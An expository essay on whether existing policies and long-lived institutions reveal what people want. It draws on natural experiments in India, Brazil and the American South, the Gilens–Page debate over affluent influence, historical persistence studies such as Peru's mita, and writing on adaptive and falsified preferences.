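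Lockwood and Weinzierl, in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, consider the idea that existing policy choices can supply the moral criteria for judging new policies. They see its appeal, since it replaces a moral decision with a factual question. But after applying the method to American taxes from 1979 to 2010, they conclude that the results either undermine the method's moral relevance or conflict with assumptions economists routinely make when evaluating policy.

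Another objection is that the method turns the results of political influence into what looks like a neutral statement of social values. Suppose the top earners in the bracket example successfully lobby for a cut in their tax rate from 50% to 30%. With the same elasticity, their weight rises from 0.4 to 0.74. An analyst who treats the new weight as society's view will then count their gains for more when judging the next road or tax, because their lobbying worked. Hendren can accept the new number, since at the lower rate it would cost the government more to give top earners another dollar. But that higher cost is no reason to think that top earners now deserve more.

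The objection is clearer with tariffs. The 2017 tariffs imply that a dollar for someone in the clothing industry counts roughly five times as much as a dollar for a nurse, and few people would want a hospital's planners to use those weights. The appeal to elections only partly answers this, because voters choose between whole programmes. Dutch voters who wanted very different weights on the rich and poor had no major party that offered them.

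The weights also depend on the institutions that produced them. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict how a limit on political contributions would change the weights or the tariffs, because they deliberately left out any model of the political process.

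## Does public policy change when power changes hands?

In most of the best-studied cases where a group gained votes or offices, policy moved towards what that group wanted. Village councils in India provided more drinking water when women led them, and Brazilian states spent more on health care once the votes of less educated people began to count. These cases help to separate the effect of power from the effect of how strongly people want something, because power changed while preferences probably stayed much the same.

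The extra influence of the affluent is much harder to measure in ordinary years, when nobody is gaining or losing power. The best-known American study concluded that middle-income people have almost no influence of their own, but its data may not support this conclusion.

### Women at the head of village councils

In 1992, an amendment to India's constitution required states to reserve a third of all village council headships for women. A council covers about 10,000 people and manages local works such as wells and roads. Officials listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved every third one, starting with the first. The numbers were unrelated to what villagers wanted, so preferences in reserved and unreserved councils should have been the same on average.

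*Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) surveyed 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 hamlets in a much poorer district of Rajasthan. Women led every reserved council, but only 6.5% of the others in West Bengal and 1.7% in Rajasthan. To find out what men and women wanted, Chattopadhyay and Duflo recorded the requests that villagers had made to their councils in the previous six months. The first two columns of the table show the share of each sex's requests for public works that concerned each item. The last two show what villages got over about two years.

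| | Women's requests | Men's requests | Reserved councils | Other councils |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water, West Bengal | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired | 14.7 |
| Water, Rajasthan | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired | 4.7 |
| Roads, West Bengal | 31% | 25% | 41% in good condition | 23% |
| Roads, Rajasthan | 13% | 23% | 90% in good condition | 98% |
| Irrigation, West Bengal | 4% | 20% | 3.0 facilities built or repaired | 3.4 |

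The evidence on roads is the most convincing. Women asked for roads more often than men did in West Bengal, where women do most of the paid work on roads, but less often in Rajasthan, where men travel long distances to look for work. Roads were better under women leaders in West Bengal and worse in Rajasthan. If women had simply been more energetic leaders, roads should have improved in both places. Irrigation fits the pattern less well, since men in West Bengal asked for it five times as often as women, but reserved councils didn't provide significantly less of it.

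Women leaders were also poorer and less experienced than men, and less likely to run again. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore compared them with men who were new to office, men whose seats would be reserved for women at the next election, and (among leaders from disadvantaged castes and tribes) men of similar means. The estimated difference in water facilities in West Bengal stayed between about 8 and 11, but the main estimate of 9 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 17. The two districts studied also can't represent all of India.

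The results suggest that holding office is itself a form of power. Women leaders were no more responsive than men to complaints from women in a particular village, but they provided more water because they wanted more themselves. Two common theories predict that the leader's sex would make no difference to policy. If candidates compete for the median voter, the winner's sex shouldn't matter, because the same people vote either way. And if villagers bargained efficiently, they would build the same wells and roads whoever was in charge, and women would take their extra power as money.

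Two such villages differed because one council's place on a list had put a woman in charge. A learner that compared them would wrongly conclude that people in one village cared more about water.

### Votes for American women

Some American states let women vote decades before 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment extended the right to the whole country. Grant Miller used these differences in timing to study the effects of suffrage in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). He found that soon after women gained the vote, legislators changed how they voted and local spending on public health rose sharply. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The fall came entirely from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent, as one would expect if the campaigns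 were responsible.

The main reason for doubt is that states chose when to let women vote. A state where reformers were gaining influence might have adopted both women's suffrage and hygiene campaigns for that reason. This explanation is less likely because the changes were sudden and because the federal amendment imposed suffrage on states that hadn't chosen it.

*Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) examined 3,167 Brazilian municipalities between 2000 and 2015 and found that deaths among children under five declined when women became mayors or held at least 20% of legislative seats. A similar doubt applies more strongly here. Voters who elect women may also want better child health care, and might have got it from male politicians too.

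In a well-founded study, *Does gender matter for political leadership?*, Ferreira and Gyourko (2014) compared American cities where a woman narrowly won the mayoral election with cities where a woman narrowly lost to a man. The mayor's sex had no detectable effect on the size of city government, what the city spent its money on, or crime. This may differ from the results in India because both candidates in a close American race have already had to appeal to about half the voters, while India's reservation of offices for women brought in women who would almost never have reached office otherwise. American men and women may also disagree less than Indian men and women about what local government should do.

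### A voting machine in Brazil

Until 1994, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. In the early 1990s, 23% of adults couldn't read or write a simple note, and the ballots had only written instructions. In São Paulo in 1998, a voter had to pick one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Many people left their ballots blank or made mistakes, and their votes didn't count.

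The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a keypad like a telephone's. When a voter types a number, the machine shows the candidate's photograph or warns her that no such candidate exists. The authority mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the machine's head designer called the fall in wasted votes a surprise. The case is unusually informative because these voters gained power as a side effect of a new way of counting, whereas groups often win the vote because they have already become powerful or because public opinion has changed.

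In 1998, Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for every municipality, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compares municipalities just above and just below this threshold. The machines cut wasted votes in state legislative elections by more than 10% of turnout, with larger effects where more people were illiterate. Turnout didn't change, but left-wing parties gained a larger share of the vote.

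State governments provide much of the health care that poorer Brazilians use, so Fujiwara needed to compare whole states. Municipalities above the threshold switched to the machines in 1998, and the rest switched in 2002. In a state with 70% of its voters in municipalities above the threshold, 70% of voters switched in 1998 and 30% in 2002. In a state with only 20% above the threshold, 20% switched in 1998 and 80% in 2002. If the machines raised health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. Fujiwara found this reversal. Another cause could explain it only if that cause also changed direction at the same elections.

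Giving about a tenth of voters an effective vote raised state health spending by an estimated 34% over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the share with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share whose babies weighed under 2.5 kg at birth fell by 0.5 points, or about 7% of its average level. Neither changed for more educated mothers, who were more likely to use private doctors.

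However, *Free or fair elections?* points out that the machines also made it harder to add votes to the tally sheets after voting ended, which people had been doing with paper ballots. Some of the extra health spending may therefore have come from politicians who could no longer rely on a false count. This would still be an effect of a change in power, since being able to add false votes gives someone a great deal of power. But the 34% figure would then be a poor measure of how much difference the votes of less educated people made. The estimate also rests on only 27 states, counting the federal district.

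### Black voters and state money in the American South

Seven southern states required people to pass a literacy test before registering to vote, and officials used the tests mainly to keep Black people from registering. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished these tests. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration in those states rose from 34% to 57%. In the southern states without tests, it rose from 60% to 71%.

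Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, studied state funding for local governments, nearly three quarters of which was for education. They combined three comparisons: before and after the Voting Rights Act, between counties with more and fewer Black residents, and between states that had used literacy tests and states that hadn't. The last comparison matters because money might have moved towards Black areas across the South even without the Act.

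Ending the tests raised state money per person by about 5% for each additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of a county's population. A county that was 40% Black would therefore gain about 15% relative to one that was 10% Black. The increase was 12.4% in the average county in a state that had used the tests. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports a slightly higher effect from later work by Cascio and Washington, with a 16.4% increase overall. The published version of *Valuing the Vote* (2014) uses the same basic design over a 20-year period.

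Very few Black politicians held state office during these years, and none was a southern governor. The money shifted because white politicians needed Black votes. George Wallace of Alabama promised "Segregation forever!" when he became governor in 1963, but at his 1971 inauguration he declared that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. His private preferences probably hadn't changed as much as his electorate had. The Indian case shows the effect of changing who holds office, while the southern case shows that votes can change policy even when the same group stays in office.

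The 1960s brought other changes to the South, including school desegregation and protests by Black activists. Cascio and Washington found similar effects when they allowed for the possibility that these changes mattered more in the states that had used literacy tests. The data on state money can't show who within a county benefited, but more Black teenagers were in school in the areas that gained money, which suggests that at least some of it reached them.

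In the 1960s, American courts also made states redraw their legislative districts to have equal populations, which changed how much each vote counted but not who could vote. Until then, a thinly populated rural county could have far more seats per person than a city. Counties that lost seats then received a smaller share of state money per person, and economists estimate that the reform redirected about $7 billion a year.

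Evidence from comparisons between countries is less clear. Fujiwara cites studies in which democracy increased government spending, but also a 2004 study by Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin that found no difference between the policies of democracies and autocracies. Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them is a weaker test than the studies that used a list of village councils or a shortage of voting machines. Still, the mixed results are a reason to doubt that every extension of the vote has effects as large as those in Brazil.

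### Whose opinions does American policy follow?

Most of the time, no reform is shifting power, so political scientists have to look for influence in the ordinary relationship between public opinion and policy. Martin Gilens assembled the largest American dataset for this purpose, with 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that each asked people whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the change happened within four years.

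In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page added the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. They used each kind of opinion alone to predict whether a change would happen, then all three together. The numbers below measure how strongly each one predicts change.

| | Alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with median income | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
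| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinions of middle-income people predict policy well on their own, but not when the regression also includes the opinions of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. With all three included, the estimated chance of a policy change is about 30% whether a small minority or a large majority of middle-income people favours it. When support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, the chance rises from 18% to 45%. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy.

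People in the middle often get what they want even without independent influence, because the affluent usually want it too. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". Interest groups represent the public poorly. Their positions have almost no correlation with median opinion (0.04), and for business groups the correlation is slightly negative.

The same data show another problem with inferring preferences from the status quo. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43% of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this partly to the design of American government, in which a proposal can fail at many points. So even if everyone had equal power, a learner that treated existing law as a record of what Americans want would be wrong about most of the changes that 80% of them supported.

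### When two groups want nearly the same thing

Critics doubt that anyone can use these data to separate the influence of middle-income people from that of the affluent. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the two groups' opinions. Affluent opinion therefore predicts about 88% of the variation in median opinion (0.94²), leaving only 12% with which to detect any separate influence.

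Gilens and Page give a correlation of 0.78, which would leave 39%. The difference comes from a correction for measurement error. An oddly worded poll question may push everyone's answers in the same direction, making the two groups look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated the size of these shared errors and removed them. Enns argues that they almost certainly removed too much, and shows that the results are sensitive to this estimate. The near-zero figure for the middle therefore depends on the size of the errors, which can't be determined from the data. Bashir (2015) also used simulations to argue that the method tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle.

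*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) takes a simpler approach and counts how often each income group gets its way. Majorities of the affluent and middle-income groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. With so few cases, the true figure for the affluent could easily be anywhere between 46% and 60%. Changes that only the poor supported happened about 19% of the time, compared with about 38% for changes that only the affluent supported.

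Gilens and Page had answers to much of this. They argued that agreement between two groups doesn't show that politicians listen to both, and that people who get their way only when richer people happen to agree with them have no protection when richer people disagree. The disagreements also concern important subjects, such as taxes, trade, the regulation of companies and abortion. And if 51% of one group and 49% of the other favour a change, a count of majorities classes the question as a conflict, although the two groups hardly differ. *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) was Gilens's reply to an earlier version of Enns's objection.

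This reply is right about influence but less relevant to what the middle loses. The middle loses little from unequal power as long as the two groups agree, as in the example of the vase that everyone wants whole.

### How leaving out the agreements can mislead

Gilens had tried to solve the problem of similar opinions by keeping only questions on which support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On the 723 questions where the affluent and the poor differed this much, affluent opinion predicted policy (0.46) and the opinions of the poor didn't (0.02). Other researchers adopted the method, which seems sensible because a disagreement should reveal who has more power.

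Enns argues that it produces Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that exists within each of two sets of data disappears in the combined data. In the invented figures below, the first set contains policies that the affluent like more than the poor do, and the second contains policies that the poor like more.

| Support among the poor | Chance of adoption, first set | Chance of adoption, second set | Average |
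| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | none in this set | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 80% | none in this set | 40% | 40% |

Within each set, greater support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. But the policies in the first set have the least support among the poor and pass more often, so in the last column the opinions of the poor seem to make no difference.

Enns tested this by simulating 1,000 datasets that resembled the real one, except that the rich and the poor had equal influence. Gilens's method gave typical estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the real results. When Enns allowed the two sets to have different average chances of adoption in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He found the same problem in studies of men and women, including one that had concluded that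 American policy moved against women's wishes.

The estimates of 0.33 and 0.31 are not evidence of equal influence. Enns ran further simulations in which only the affluent mattered, and a corrected version of the method again gave nearly equal estimates (0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent), as it did when only the poor mattered. He concludes that these data can't show whose opinions policy follows, at least when the groups differ by income, sex or party.

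The correction also doesn't explain why the odds of adoption were higher for policies the poor liked less. Among policies with equal support from the affluent, those that the poor liked much less than the affluent did had about twice the odds of those that the poor liked much more. For example, 81% of the affluent supported each of two policies, ending a tax penalty on married couples and helping students who couldn't afford college. Only 52% of the poor supported ending the tax penalty, while 94% supported helping students, but ending the tax penalty belongs to the group with the higher odds.

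Equal influence can't explain this, because extra support among the poor should then have helped. Nor can the influence of the affluent, whose support is the same in both cases. Something else must have favoured the policies that the poor liked less. Enns suggests it could be business groups, the very rich or politicians' own views. Cost may matter too, since the policies that the poor liked more in his examples are all expensive: student aid, extra money for Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for older people), a larger defence budget and a border fence.

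The data are more informative when the public is treated as a whole instead of being split by income. Enns compared public opinion with the positions of interest groups, which differ enough from it to tell the two apart. Public opinion predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups (3.1 against 2.4, a difference that could be due to chance), and those of membership groups such as unions came third at 1.1.

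### Other evidence from inside and outside the United States

Some American studies use different data from Gilens's. Californians often vote directly on laws, so Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013), whom Enns cites, could compare legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They didn't find that lower income meant less representation. Larry Bartels found that senators were more responsive to richer constituents, but he couldn't rule out equal responsiveness in the House of Representatives. When Bhatti and Erikson repeated his Senate analysis with much larger surveys, the difference between income groups disappeared.

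Researchers who used Gilens's approach in northern Europe, including Schakel (2021) in the Netherlands and Mathisen (2022) in Norway, also found that policy favoured the affluent. They found this even though incomes there are more equal, unions are stronger and public money pays for much of the campaigning. The affluent may have advantages that don't depend on campaign donations, such as more education or more friends in government. Or the method may produce the same result wherever people use it, as Enns's simulations suggest. Enns names both Schakel and Mathisen among those who analysed only the questions on which income groups disagreed.

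Studies that compare results across many settings find smaller or less consistent differences. Enns cites Elkjær and Klitgaard's systematic review (2024) as part of a literature that finds the gap depends on the policy and the party in power, and that policy sometimes follows the preferences of the middle or the poor more closely. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell compared how often policy matched the preferences of different income groups in a range of countries. Like the count of wins and losses in the United States, their measure shows who gets the policies they want, but not whether they caused them.

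### How large is the advantage of the affluent?

The difference in results between the middle and the affluent looks small. The American estimate of 53% to 47% is consistent with a slight edge elsewhere, and neither finding depends on the disputed regressions. The difference in influence is much less certain, because Gilens's data fit politicians who listen to both groups equally as well as politicians who listen only to the affluent.

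The poor seem to be at a larger disadvantage, since changes that only they supported happened half as often as changes that only the affluent supported. The natural experiments give better evidence that their lack of power is part of the reason. When less educated Brazilians and Black southerners gained effective votes, public spending shifted towards them within a few years, so their earlier lack of services can't have been due only to weak preferences. But the system had almost shut these people out, so the effects don't show how much influence a poor citizen has once she can vote as easily as anyone else.

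Surveys provide very little information about the very rich because a national poll includes too few of them. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires held much of the influence they had found, but they couldn't check this with polling data. Enns adds that the views of people at the 90th percentile are a poor guide to what the very rich want. A family at that percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Some donor networks ask for more than that in contributions each year.

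Polls also mostly ask about proposals already under discussion. If a group is powerful enough to keep an idea off the agenda, pollsters may never ask about it, and the 1,779 questions won't reflect the group's success.

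## Does the survival of old arrangements show that people accept them?

The survival of an arrangement is good evidence that people accept it only if they could have left it, objected to it or replaced it without suffering serious harm for trying. Spain ran a system of forced labour in Peru for almost 240 years, but that doesn't show that Peruvian villagers wanted it. Nor does the survival of some American towns beside rapids show that Americans like rapids, since those rapids mattered only when traders had to carry their goods around them.

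Defenders of old institutions still have a serious argument, but much of it is about whether they are useful, not whether people agreed to them.

### The case for leaving old rules alone

The politician Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's stock of reason was small and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Generations adjust a custom in response to problems that nobody wrote down, so a reformer who can't see the point of it may not know what it prevents. Burke accepted gradual reform because he thought a state with no means of change could not preserve itself.

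Hayek gave this argument an evolutionary form. He argued that groups come to follow rules about property, honesty and contracts largely by accident. Groups with better rules grow and attract newcomers, and other groups copy them, so the surviving rules reflect more experience than any planner has. But he also wrote, in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), that people tend to dislike many of these rules and usually don't understand why they matter. On his account, a rule survives because it helps a group grow, whether or not its members want it. A rule that made half of a group serve the other half could survive if it helped the group win wars.

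Other economists tie institutions more closely to what people want. Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, argued that property rights develop when their benefits exceed the costs of defining and enforcing them. His main example was the Indigenous hunters of the Labrador peninsula, who had no private hunting grounds in the mid-17th century but had them by the early 18th. The fur trade began in between. Each beaver trapped left fewer for other hunters. This mattered little while people hunted for their own use, but once they could sell the furs, overtrapping became a danger and dividing up the land became worthwhile.

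On the southwestern plains, people hunted animals that wandered over wide areas and had less commercial value, at least until Europeans brought cattle. Demsetz reasoned that people there didn't set up private rights to land because keeping such animals on one family's land would have cost too much. His theory can therefore explain why a right is missing as well as why it exists. But it compares total benefits with total costs, and doesn't determine who gets the land. If fencing a common adds 100 to a landowner's income and takes 60 from the villagers who grazed animals there, the benefits exceed the costs, but the villagers have no reason to accept the fence.

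A related argument comes from Ronald Coase, who pointed out in 1960 that people who can bargain freely and enforce their deals won't leave gains unclaimed. If serfdom harmed peasants more than it benefited their lords, the peasants could have paid the lords to end it, and both would have gained. On this view, an arrangement that lasts for centuries can't have been very wasteful. In 1971 the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas even described serfdom as a voluntary contract in which peasants worked for a lord in exchange for protection and justice.

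Ogilvie (2007), in *‘Whatever Is, Is Right’?*, found similar accounts of village communes, guilds, noble feuds and even lynching. In one case, the evidence that medieval trade fairs were efficient was simply that they had lasted so long. The strongest version of the approach claims that competition removes inefficient institutions even if nobody can tell which ones they are. (North himself later abandoned the efficiency approach.)

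Ogilvie objects that these accounts rarely specify for whom an institution was efficient. A guild could serve its members very well while harming its customers and the people it kept out of the trade. Even a Pareto efficient institution can be very unjust.

### Institutions as the outcome of a struggle

Jack Knight's *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) explains institutions as by-products of conflict over who gets what. Each side wants rules that favour it, and unequal power determines which rules result. Weaker people may follow the rules because refusing would leave them even worse off. They accept the arrangement only in the sense that B accepted it in the earlier bargaining example, when she took 3 units out of 10 because her alternative was nothing.

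Few people on this side of the debate deny that institutions can also help everyone. Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* describes them as structures of cooperation that may also be structures of power. Ogilvie compares an economy to a pie that most people would like to be bigger, though they disagree about how to divide it. An institution that shrinks the pie can survive if it gives powerful people a large enough slice. She concludes that conflicts over how to divide the pie explain serfdom, village communities and guilds better than efficiency does.

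Coase's argument still needs an answer, because lords and peasants could presumably have produced more and shared the gain. Part of the answer is that only some people can bargain easily. The economist Randall Holcombe argues that members of an elite can easily make deals with one another, often leaving everyone else worse off.

Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) gives a reason why an arrangement can survive when both sides would gain from changing it, even if negotiating took no time or effort. Nobody can make powerful people keep their promises, and people who give up power can't make others compensate them for it. Suppose an estate produces 100 a year under serfdom, of which the lord takes 60 and the peasants keep 40. If the peasants were free, they would produce 150, so they could offer the lord 80 a year for their freedom and keep 70. Both sides would be better off,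 but the lord refuses because he knows the peasants would have little reason to keep paying once they were free.

The lord could instead stay in charge and promise to take only 80 of the 150. The peasants would then have to drain fields and learn new trades before the estate produced more. Once they had done so, the lord could take 110 and leave them the 40 they started with. The peasants know this, so they don't do the extra work. Serfdom continues, although both sides would prefer a different arrangement.

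A court that could enforce the promise would solve the problem, but the lord often controls the court. When Russia freed its serfs in 1861, the state took on the role of enforcer. It paid landowners most of their compensation and charged the former serfs for it in instalments due over 49 years. After the revolution of 1905, the state cancelled the remaining instalments, so landowners who had relied instead on the peasants' promise to pay would have had good reason to worry.

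Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*. Participants reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to bind themselves to their promises, even when doing so required a transfer of political power. Players in a laboratory risk much less than a landowner does, but the experiment supports the view that weak commitment can keep wasteful arrangements in place.

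### Forced labour in Peru and Java

From 1573, Spain required more than 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men at a time to work in silver and mercury mines. If a community's leaders couldn't supply enough men, they had to pay for hired workers. The system, called the mita, lasted until 1812, by which time the silver deposits were exhausted.

Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, notes that some men escaped the mita by leaving their communities. They had to give up their land and families, and they faced severe punishment if caught. Those who got away had to pay extra taxes as outsiders or attach themselves to a large estate. In 1689, the ratio of men to women was 22% lower in mita districts than in the surrounding districts. This shortage of men is better evidence of how these communities viewed the mita than its survival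 is.

To measure the mita's effects today, Dell compared districts on either side of the old boundary. She used only a stretch of the boundary where altitude and ethnic composition are similar on both sides, and where records from just before 1573 show no difference in taxes or population. She estimates that the mita lowers household consumption by about 25% in the affected districts and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points.

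Dell proposes that powerful landowners benefited ordinary people in some ways. Colonial policy restricted large estates in mita districts because estates would have competed with the mines for workers. Elsewhere, estate owners had secure land and successfully lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use to reach markets. These owners weren't trying to make ordinary people prosperous, but Dell concludes that they protected people from even worse exploitation by the state.

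Forced labour can also leave useful things behind. In the 1830s, the Dutch colonial government began forcing Javanese peasants to grow sugar cane for its factories. Dell and Olken (2020), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared the areas around these factories with nearby places that were equally suitable for a factory. The areas around the old factories are now richer and more industrial, with better infrastructure and more education. Villages that had to grow cane also have more schools.

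This comparison is between places inside colonial Java, so it can't show how Java would have developed without the Dutch. It also doesn't show whether people consented to the system. A peasant could have hated cutting cane for a factory whose railway later helped her great-grandchildren, so higher incomes today aren't evidence that she approved. Similarly, low incomes in Peru today may reflect a lack of roads rather than a lack of interest in prosperity.

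### Old maps and old rapids

In the late 1930s, a US federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, mapped more than 200 cities and graded their neighbourhoods by risk to lenders, marking in red those it thought riskiest. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) compared neighbourhoods on either side of the maps' boundaries and concluded that lower grades reduced home ownership and house values for decades and increased segregation.

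Other economic historians doubt that the maps did so much. Fishback, Rose and colleagues found in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2022) that the Federal Housing Administration, a different agency, had largely excluded Black neighbourhoods from its mortgage insurance before the maps existed. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues found in *The HOLC Maps* (2023) that racial bias in drawing the maps explains little of the grading, because earlier discrimination had already pushed most Black families into poor neighbourhoods. The two sides disagree about which decisions did the damage, but neither treats the pattern as a record of where Black families wanted to live.

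Patterns can also persist without anyone using power to maintain them. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies American towns that formed where rapids or falls blocked river traffic, so that people had to haul goods overland. Traders and the businesses that served them settled there, and some falls powered early factories. Those advantages disappeared long ago, but the towns remain. Richmond, Virginia, for example, grew up at the falls of the James River.

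People stay in Richmond largely because other people, jobs and shops are there. A learner could correctly infer that they value these things, but not that they value the falls or would choose the same site if everyone could move together. Each resident may be choosing sensibly, given where everyone else lives, even if a different site would now suit all of them better.

### Do the statistics hold up?

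Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argues that many studies of long-run historical effects may have found patterns in noise. Nearby places tend to resemble one another, so high and low values cluster on a map of incomes, as they would on a map of medieval heresy trials. Areas with high incomes will therefore often coincide with areas that had many trials, or few, by chance.

Kelly simulated this by generating pairs of unrelated variables at 200 random points on a square. A standard test should wrongly report a relationship about 5% of the time, but it did so nearly half the time when the similarity between neighbours extended over three tenths of the square's width. He then checked 27 published studies and found that only about a quarter of the results were robust to this problem. In a later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, he found that simple controls for geographical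 trends typically cut the estimated effects in 25 studies by more than half.

Kelly's original test can be criticized for using each study's simplest regression, without controls for other differences between places. But *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly 2024), an expanded version of the work, used regressions with full controls, and the studies did even worse. Only two of the 30 had effects significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level.

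A better reply, at least for Peru, is that Dell compares neighbouring districts that looked alike before the mita, which makes a gradual trend across the country a less likely explanation. Her result for children's heights also rests on much more data than her result for consumption, and she acknowledges that the consumption survey has little power to test more flexible models. Conley and Kelly name her study as a prominent example of the literature, but say they aren't trying to disprove any individual finding. An effect that isn't statistically significant may still be large if the data are too poor to measure it.

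The critique makes the 25% figure for Peru less certain. But the evidence that the mita lasted for centuries because Spain enforced it comes from historical records, not a regression, so the critique doesn't affect it.

### Wanting only what is available

People may live with an arrangement that is bad for them because they are forced to, but also because they have stopped wanting anything better. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which is one that has shifted to fit what one can get.

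Elster distinguishes adapting to one's options from learning about them. Suppose a woman who has always lived in the country says she prefers it, then moves to a city and comes to prefer cities. If she moves back and prefers the country again, she has probably just adapted to wherever she was. If she had learned something about both places, her preference for cities should mostly survive the move back. The test requires a change in her options, so we can't apply it to someone who has only ever had one option.

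Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty and to inequality between men and women. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. More plausibly, they had learned to expect less, though some may have felt unable to complain to an interviewer.

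Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert area of southern India were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but seemed to feel no anger about their conditions. After a government programme brought them together and gave them information, they began to demand better. Nussbaum concludes that existing desires can't be the only standard for judging a society. Before the programme, a learner would have got the same answer from asking these women what they wanted as from observing that they didn't protest.

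### Can outsiders tell when a preference is adaptive?

Outsiders who dismiss people's preferences as adaptive can easily be wrong, and can be insulting even when they mean well. Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), discusses women in a religious community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore veils in public. They complained about parts of this life, but it supported their family's standing and income. They understood their situation well and had made the best bargain they could. An outsider who assumed they had been brainwashed would have missed their complaints and their reasons for living this way.

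Elizabeth Barnes raises a related objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say they are happy with their bodies and wouldn't want to change them. Someone who already believes disability makes life worse can dismiss this as adaptation, but the same reasoning could discredit anything that members of a supposedly unfortunate group say about their own lives.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) keeps the concept of adaptive preferences but narrows it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably revise under better ones. Even then, she argues, an outsider shouldn't conclude that the person can't make her own decisions. A woman who eats less than her husband may believe that she deserves less, or she may be making sure that the family's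 only earner can work. These cases call for different kinds of help, and the best way to tell them apart is to talk with her.

Khader's approach seems right for an aid worker, who can have that conversation, but it is much harder to apply to a snapshot of the world. A learner that takes all contentment at face value will neglect people who have given up hope. If it instead discounts contentment wherever people are poor, it will replace their values with those of its designers.

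### Hidden opposition

Some people know what they want but keep quiet about it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his model, each person weighs the relief of speaking honestly against the danger, which falls as more people speak out.

Suppose ten people all dislike their government. One will protest alone. Each of the other nine will join only once a certain number of people are already protesting: 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests and nobody follows, so the government appears to have the support of the other nine. Now suppose one of the two people who needed 2 becomes slightly braver and needs only 1. She joins, which brings in the person who still needs 2, then the one who needs 3, and so on until nine people are protesting. The government has lost nearly all of its apparent support, though people's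 opinions of it have barely changed.

Kuran used the model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes, but not so quickly, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. Their surprise is easier to explain if many opponents of the government hadn't known how many other people opposed it.

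This account's weakness is that it can explain almost any silence after the fact. Once a government has fallen, people also have reasons to claim that they had always opposed it. Researchers therefore try to measure hidden preferences beforehand. In a list experiment, participants say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it.

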